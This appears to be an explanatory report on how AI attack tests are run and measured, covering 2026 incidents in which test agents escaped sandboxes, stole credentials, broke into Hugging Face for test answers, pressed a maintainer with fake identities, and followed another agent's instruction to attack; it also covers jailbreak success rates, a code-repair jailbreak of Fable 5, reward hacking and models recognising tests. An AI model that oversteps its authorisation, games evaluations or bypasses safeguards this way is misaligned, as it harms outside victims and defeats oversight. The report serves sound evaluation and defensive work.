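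The agents got out of the sandbox, guessed that Hugging Face held the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, also took part. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other services, including the company's messaging platform. They also took control of some of OpenAI's research computers, but did not affect its customers' data.

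The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the hidden code. They had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they had found the code, but OpenAI's version did not.

Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in messages to one another came from those 198. OpenAI had not meant the agents to exchange messages. Some agents called the break-in unethical and refused to join. One hesitated because nobody had authorised it to attack a real company, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

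OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach, even though its sandbox had flaws that nobody knew about. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet when it should not have been able to. On June 27, an alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, and they advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity knocked out a shared software service on July 4, and staff then discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

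Afterwards, Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI locked away the research model and blocked ExploitGym. It also began to require automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. The monitoring covers the model's working notes as well as its actions. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had by then studied the incident and become better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

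The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent". But a company must make the same repairs after a breach whatever the motive, and the incident raised questions about who is liable and how soon they must disclose the breach.

### Other tests that reached real targets

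One week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test machines. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one agent's sustained effort. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

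In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sandbox. It wanted them to be able to download tools as a human attacker would, and it had also switched off the developers' classifiers. Mistakes in the set-up made the misbehaviour worse, because some prompts led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

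OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, the red-teaming company. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, code that Claude had written to attack a fictional company ran on 15 real computers. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything.

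Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website in an Irregular test because of a shared name, and The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that Meta's models were involved too. So one misconfigured environment can expose outsiders to several developers' models at once. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announced a white paper on running such tests securely.

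The three Claude models in the July announcement behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, realised this and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better, but warned that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. Testers can't assume that the next model will behave better, because in September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted forbidden attacks on software supply chains (the software that other programs rely on) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

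### Rules of engagement for an AI attacker

Firms that test security by breaking into their clients' buildings reduce the harm from mistakes by having a control group that knows about the test, setting written limits on places, hours and methods, and providing a phone number that guards can call. At Bulletproof, one such firm, on-site work also usually lasts only three to five days. Some of these rules suit AI tests better than others.

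Written limits carry over, but they have to reach the agent as well as the people who signed the agreement. AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not specify how they could use the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to put the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, worded as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may convince the agent that everything it finds is part of the exercise.

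Even a clear prompt is a weaker restraint than a contract, because a person hired to break in can lose their job or go to prison for ignoring the agreed limits, and an AI agent can't. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had recognised that the company was real, and agents at OpenAI continued after noting that they probably lacked permission. The limits therefore have to be built into the network too, so that they are hard to break.

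Telling only a small control group about a test works badly when the aim is to measure what an AI model can do. The practice keeps the test secret from security staff so that testers can see how they react, which is still useful for covert attacks on an AI company. Measuring a model's abilities doesn't require surprising anyone, and secrecy only delays the alarm if something goes wrong. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not realise that agents had been exchanging messages, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Everyone who watches the company's network should know that such a test is running and what it is supposed to look like.

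Neither arrangement helps an outsider like Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any test and had no number to call. OpenAI had authorised a test of its own models, but it could not authorise an attack on another company's servers.

Agreed testing hours matter more for AI than they might seem. The Hugging Face break-in took place over a weekend, and AISI's agents were active from a Saturday until the following Tuesday. Running the most dangerous tests only while someone is watching would slow testing but have few other drawbacks.

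The stop signal is the most important rule to carry over, and a person may be too slow to give it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of the company's servers. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came on the third day after the first forbidden action. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic has gone further for its own tests and uses a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. An automatic stop will sometimes ruin a legitimate run, but that is better than letting a harmful one continue.

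Testers may also be removing more safeguards than they need to. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models attempting ExploitGym could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they ran with the standing instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. A hacking test has to switch off whatever makes the model refuse to hack, but it may not have to drop the instructions that keep the model to its task. A more cautious agent might score lower, so testers would need to measure the difference.

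### Isolating the test

AISI's sandbox worked as intended, in that no agent tried to attack the institute's own systems. But the agents had internet access, so the sandbox did not protect anyone else. Isolation has to protect outside systems as well as the tester's own.

Anthropic advises outside testers to use a hardened sandbox that has no internet access and can connect only to the model. Testers should check these restrictions before every evaluation instead of trusting the configuration. They should also ask the model to look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should confirm that each task can be solved in principle, because agents given a broken or impossible task tend to look for a solution outside it.

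OpenAI is planning on the assumption that any single barrier will fail. It is adding separate network controls around the sandbox and around the group of computers that hosts it, and isolating or replacing the shared services that both depend on. AISI will now require testers to justify internet access each time.

These measures make tests less realistic. An agent that can't download a tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed, leading its developer to underestimate what it can do. One way round this is to simulate the outside world. To study a model it had deliberately trained to cheat, Anthropic had another language model make up the result of every command, so the attacks had nothing real to damage. Such a test can show which attacks a model would attempt, but it is a poor guide to whether they would work.

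Isolation can also fail. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents escaped. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that people will struggle to build a secure enclosure for something far more intelligent than they are. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to start during a model's training instead of just before its release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. The OpenAI breach supports his argument, since the model mainly responsible was never going to be released.

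### Handling what a test produces

A hostile test leaves dangerous material behind even when it goes well. Its records may contain working attack code or instructions for a weapon, and can distress the people who have to read them. In the July incidents, the material also included stolen data, live credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

What a test leaves behind can help the next attacker, which may be another AI agent. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. At OpenAI, agents on a separate run regained control of a system using material left from the earlier break-in. So testers need to wipe the environment between runs as well as at the end. AISI also had to work with GitHub, which hosted the targeted software project, to remove what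 the agents had left there.

Testers should report new software flaws to whoever can fix them before anybody publishes the details. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had used. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims and promised to release one with light redactions. Withholding transcripts makes the incidents harder for outsiders to assess, although Anthropic planned to give METR all of them for an independent review.

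Safeguards can also hinder the response to an incident. When Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, the commercial AI models it tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

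### The price of an unpublished flaw

A hacking test needs flaws for the model to exploit, but if those flaws are already public, the model may remember the solutions from its training. Axios reports that EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, received a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, one requiring models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the market where hackers sell them. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments, which bid up the prices.

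At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. The buyer would also have to choose between keeping each flaw secret, which leaves the software's users exposed, and reporting it, which leads to a fix and soon to public descriptions that spoil the test. Buying flaws gives sellers another reason to stay in business. But if a tester buys a flaw and eventually reports it, a hostile government may not get to keep it.

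One leading AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" to discover new flaws. This is reasonable if it means studying published code, but probing live systems would deliberately repeat the July attacks.

Testers can also let models look for flaws in real products under controlled conditions. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences, and nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Such tests can work without any purchases. In December 2025, Irregular reported that its tests had found three previously unknown flaws in two pieces of software, and that the software's makers had since fixed them.

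If nobody has planted a flaw for the agent to find, nobody knows whether one exists. A test like this can't meet Anthropic's requirement that testers confirm each task is solvable, and OpenAI's agents were mostly discussing impossible tasks when they went looking for answers elsewhere. Anyone who runs such a test needs an agent that can report failure without being penalised for it. OpenAI has begun to train its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. Until that training is shown to work, tests without a known solution belong in the most tightly sealed environments.

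## What the numbers from a test show

Reports on AI red-teaming usually summarise a test with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, as judged by a stated rule. At the pharmacy, 30 of the testers' 600 conversations contained a reply that broke the written rules, a rate of 5%. With the filter on, 12 of those replies still reached the customer, a rate of 2%.

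Both figures depend on choices the pharmacy made. The testers could have asked about riskier medicines, a stricter pharmacist could have marked the replies, or each tester could have asked every question ten times. Any of these would have changed the rate even though the chatbot stayed the same. If a rival chain reports 3% for its own chatbot, nobody can tell from the two numbers alone which chatbot is safer.

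In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both are accurate. They liken a common mistake in jailbreak studies to judging a new drug by comparing the share of its patients alive after two years with the share alive after three years on the old drug.

### Requests and judges

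Tests of safeguards use lists of requests that a model should refuse, but some lists include requests that it has no reason to refuse. One set of 160 supposedly harmful questions, which other researchers had used to compare jailbreaks, included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten questions about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might break it, and answering two would not. The models in the original study had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 questions on the first try, without any jailbreak. Some of the answers counted as successes were appropriate responses to reasonable questions.

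A test's results depend as much on how the responses are judged as on the list of prompts. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left the decision to the program that judged the responses.

The researchers then gave eight common judges the same 1,040 replies, which two older Llama models had produced under one type of attack. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One of the researchers marked the replies by hand and got 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, too close to tell which model was more vulnerable. Yet one judge gave Llama 2 the higher rate, at 4.4% against 1.9%, while another gave Llama 3 the higher rate, at 7.7% against 3.5%.

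Both of these judges made mistakes. The first missed many successful requests for fake news and fake reviews. The second looked at the reply without the request, and often flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other disagreements were matters of opinion. When an attack asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent and two treated it as parody.

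Even the same judge can produce different success rates, depending on the cutoff. One judge rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as success but 1.3% when only a 5 did. One person did the hand marking, so it is a reference point more than a correct answer. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm, check the judge against a sample marked by people, and report results from more than one judge.

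A judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe models look different. Suppose a judge recognises a share T of the successful attacks and counts a share F of the failed attacks as successes. If the real success rate is a, the reported rate will on average be T × a + F × (1 − a). Now suppose attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. If T is 90% and F is 30% on the first model, the reported rate is 60%. If T is 76% and F is 16% on the second, it is 46%. Very low rates are also hard to trust, because a judge that counts 2% of failed attacks as successes will report a 2% success rate even if no attack works.

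The industry group MLCommons reduces these problems in its jailbreak benchmark by using the same judges to measure how often each model's replies are acceptable with and without an attack, then reporting the difference.

### How persistence raises the rate

A real attacker can try again after a refusal. If each try succeeds with chance p and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 2% per try, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

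| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | more than 99.9% |

One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported that a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an older one. The new method collected 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one collected a single reply. An attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

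Asking a model the same question many times can work nearly as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova's team sent Llama 2 each of the 160 questions 50 times, unaltered, with the model set to vary its replies a lot. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as harmful. The original researchers had asked each question once and got 31%, and the best of the 17 jailbreaks they tested reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat asking the plain question 50 times.

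Results from public contests have the same ambiguity. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, reports a competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection against 22 AI agents. Just over 60,000 worked, or about 3%. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, Zou gives the attack success rate as 100%. Both figures can be right, presumably because he counts whether anybody ever got through rather than the share of attempts that worked.

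The formula is only a guide because real tries are not independent, and one reason is that some requests succeed more easily than others. Suppose half the requests in a list succeed on 4% of tries and the other half never succeed. The average is still 2% per try, but after 50 tries each, only about 43% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, not the 64% the formula gives. If 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, repeating them produces no further successes. Whenever the chances are uneven, putting the average into the formula overstates how many requests will succeed after repeated tries.

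Two other effects can raise or lower the success rate over repeated tries. Attackers learn from refusals, which is why OpenAI's GPT-Red did better when it could build on its earlier attempts. Developers also learn from the attempts, and may close the account or block the method before the fiftieth try. Measuring success after 1, 10 and 50 tries is therefore safer than calculating the later figures from the first.

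### Cisco's comparison of messages and conversations

In *Proprietary Problems* (May 2026), Conley and Chang measured how much a model's attack success rate changes when the attacker can hold a conversation. The two researchers, who work for the network equipment company Cisco, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models. The multi-turn attacks adapted to the model's replies, using role-play, ambiguous wording, gradual escalation, splitting a task into harmless parts and arguing with refusals.

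| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The models ranked differently on single prompts and in conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted single prompts best. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-worst result on single prompts but the best of all 15 models in conversations. GPT-5.4 nearly matched Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversations. For eight models, the two failure rates were more than 15 percentage points apart. Conley and Chang suggest manually reviewing any model with a gap this large before deploying it.

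Grok 4.1 Fast appears twice because customers can choose whether it reasons before it answers. Turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, reasoning was off by default. A buyer who read the safety score for one setting and used the other could misjudge the risk by a factor of two.

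The gaps between the two columns probably have more than one cause, because the single prompts and the multi-turn attacks differed in subject as well as conversation length. The researchers also chose prompts for their difficulty, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users will meet a harmful answer. They tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product would have. Chang told Help Net Security that these safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it.

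The multi-turn figures are also less precise than the number of attacks suggests. The 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, about 97 conversations per model. Attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Nova 2 Lite is much too large to be a result of this imprecision.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

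A criminal who wants help with a long project needs a jailbreak that keeps working, so FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) covers tests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Some framed the request in a particular way, such as role-play, and others added a false claim of authority or put the request into code. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. None of the attacks adapted to the model's replies, although some included a prepared follow-up message.

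An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests in one area (75%). Half of the requests were technical ones that would be harmful whatever reason the user gave, and outside experts reviewed these. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. Attacks that worked on at least four were tried on 24, and those that worked on at least 12 of the 24 were tried on all 72.

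| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 were variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend by testing attacks one at a time until one worked. The estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither estimate covers biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any model. All the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software,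 so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices. When the researchers varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed but the order of the models did not.

The counts are probably too low because the automated judge was strict. On 600 replies that people had also marked, it counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They can't have been spread quite evenly, since an older model, Grok 4.3, yielded ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the judge missed only 11.4% of the successes.

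The sample contained no real successes against Claude or GPT models, so it can't show how often the judge would miss one. Timm and colleagues say the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. This is well supported for Grok and Gemini, which had similar miss rates, but untested for Claude and GPT, which did best. Errors of this size are unlikely to explain a gap of 385 to zero, though they could hide a few jailbreaks.

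The judge checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct or gave the user any uplift. A count of jailbreaks also leaves out how serious each one is, which developers rate separately.

### Gray Swan's figures for newer models

Developers have since replaced many of the models in both studies. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers newer ones. According to iAfrica, the tracker combines 17 benchmarks and includes open-weight models.

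The prompt-injection results are easier to interpret because they come with a number of tries. They give the chance that a model will be compromised at least once in 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest chance, at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

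UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* states that the 15 attacks were all different. If they were also independent and equally strong, the persistence formula could be used in reverse to find each attack's chance of success, which would be about 17% against Nemotron and 0.16% against Gemini 4 Argon. Mistaking Nemotron's published 94.3% for a rate per attack would overstate that chance more than fivefold.

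The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. This can happen without anyone attacking the model. OpenAI's agents were doing something like it when they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. With so few scenarios, the small differences between the lowest rates could easily change if Gray Swan added more, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is unlikely to disappear.

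### What it means to find nothing

FAR.AI's two zeros are harder to interpret than its other results. If an attack works with chance p, then n independent tries all fail with chance (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.3%, 1,000 tries all fail about 5% of the time. So when 1,000 random attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 0.3%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries.

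A success rate below 0.3% can still leave many working attacks. FAR.AI's building blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. An attacker who picked combinations at random might need a lot of money to find one that works, and the $14,200 figure is meant to estimate that cost.

The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks and 46% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because they cost too much to run at this scale, but says they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Adaptive attacks also beat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work with most of the leading developers, Davies reported that his team had jailbroken every frontier model it tested,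 although newer safeguards had made this much harder.

A test in which no attack succeeds can still be good evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 tries without a success can rule out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. Ruling out lower rates takes more tries, about 3,000 for one in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million.

Kaur also calculates how much a test with no failures should change a developer's estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% or 0.5% of prompts. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the 1% rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher rate drops only to about 44%. Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that are both very rare and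 catastrophic, instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

A skilled attacker can provide more evidence with fewer tries. If a team that breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones fails against a new model, the odds that the model is weak fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean replies to lower the odds as much if weak models fail 0.1% of the time and strong ones 0.05%. But if a team breaks 90% of both weak and strong models, one failure would not change the odds. FAR.AI's 500 expert attacks are therefore more informative than its 1,000 random ones, because they did so well against Grok and Gemini and still found nothing against the other two models. However, the 500 all reflect one person's ideas, so they don't amount to 500 independent attempts.

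The pharmacy's retest, in which 11 of 12 repeated attacks failed, is weaker evidence than it looked. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an attack that still works half the time has an even chance of failing a single retry. To be 95% confident that a repaired attack now works less than 10% of the time, the testers would need to see it fail 29 times in a row. A program could run these repeats for all 11 attacks in a few minutes. Exploring other kinds of attack takes longer, and some testers have told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release.

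### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A model that can tell the difference might refuse more readily during a test, and so look safer than it is. It might also do badly on purpose when testers measure a dangerous ability, which Kaur notes models can do.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure a rate of 0.2%. If it recognises all of them, they will measure zero, however many questions they ask.

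More prompts don't help because the replies are no longer independent. A model might recognise a test from something all the prompts share, such as an odd writing style or an obviously invented company. Its behaviour on all 1,000 prompts would then depend on whether it had concluded that it was being tested. The 1,000 replies would give little more evidence than one, so the 0.3% limit would not apply.

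Models can misjudge whether a situation is real, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when it mistook a real company for a simulation. So a model that behaves worse when it thinks nothing is at stake may also do harm outside a test.

Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by using questions like those customers ask, as Rahn and colleagues did when they searched for categories of ordinary question. Attacks are harder to disguise because their wording tends to be unusual, as it is in Jailbreak-Zero's prompts. Developers can also check a model's working notes for remarks about being tested, and discount the results where they find any. Finding none is weaker evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because it may not write down everything that affects its answer.

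## How a finding is judged and acted on: the Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government issued an order that took the model offline because of a jailbreak that nobody has publicly shown to be universal. The government was worried about a different kind of failure from the one covered by the testers' main result.

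Before testing, the pharmacy's staff wrote down how many serious failures would delay their launch. AI developers and governments had no such rule for jailbreaks. Anthropic and the government had to decide within hours how serious this jailbreak was, and they disagreed.

### Three weeks in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos models can find unknown flaws in software and link several into a complete attack, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5's classifiers blocked many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin, and made it wider than in any earlier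 release.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the testers before launch included Anthropic staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations. Anthropic says they spent thousands of hours in total, while CyberScoop reports 1,000. The company also said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

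Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the safeguards within days and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

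On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials gave it 90 minutes to comply in a 1 p.m. call, without details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

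The company's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, and over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, and that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because a persistent attacker could still get something through. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passes these to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The pharmacy's stricter filter had a similar drawback, but Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags.

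### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when the researchers asked for that instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that test the repairs.

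A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code* that an attacker could therefore use the same request to look for weaknesses. Anthropic later reported that, in one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only test scripts, but the two may be describing the same thing, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

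### Anthropic's reading and the government's

Anthropic considered the finding minor. It tested less capable models on the same flaws, and several identified them too, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a product, no leading developer could release anything.

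Moussouris thought it was wrong even to call it a bypass, because defenders need a model that finds a flaw, repairs it and tests the repair. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is better evidence about the tool's value than about the report, which Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her had not read.

The government's reasons were broader than the jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes Lutnick's letter, which cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global,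 2026).

Anonymous officials were more specific. They told Fortune that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and one told Axios that other companies' models were not threats of the same kind because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If that is the concern, showing that weaker models can do the same task only partly answers it. A gap in Fable's safeguards gives access to a stronger model than a gap in GPT-5.5's does, and the next person to use it might ask for something harder.

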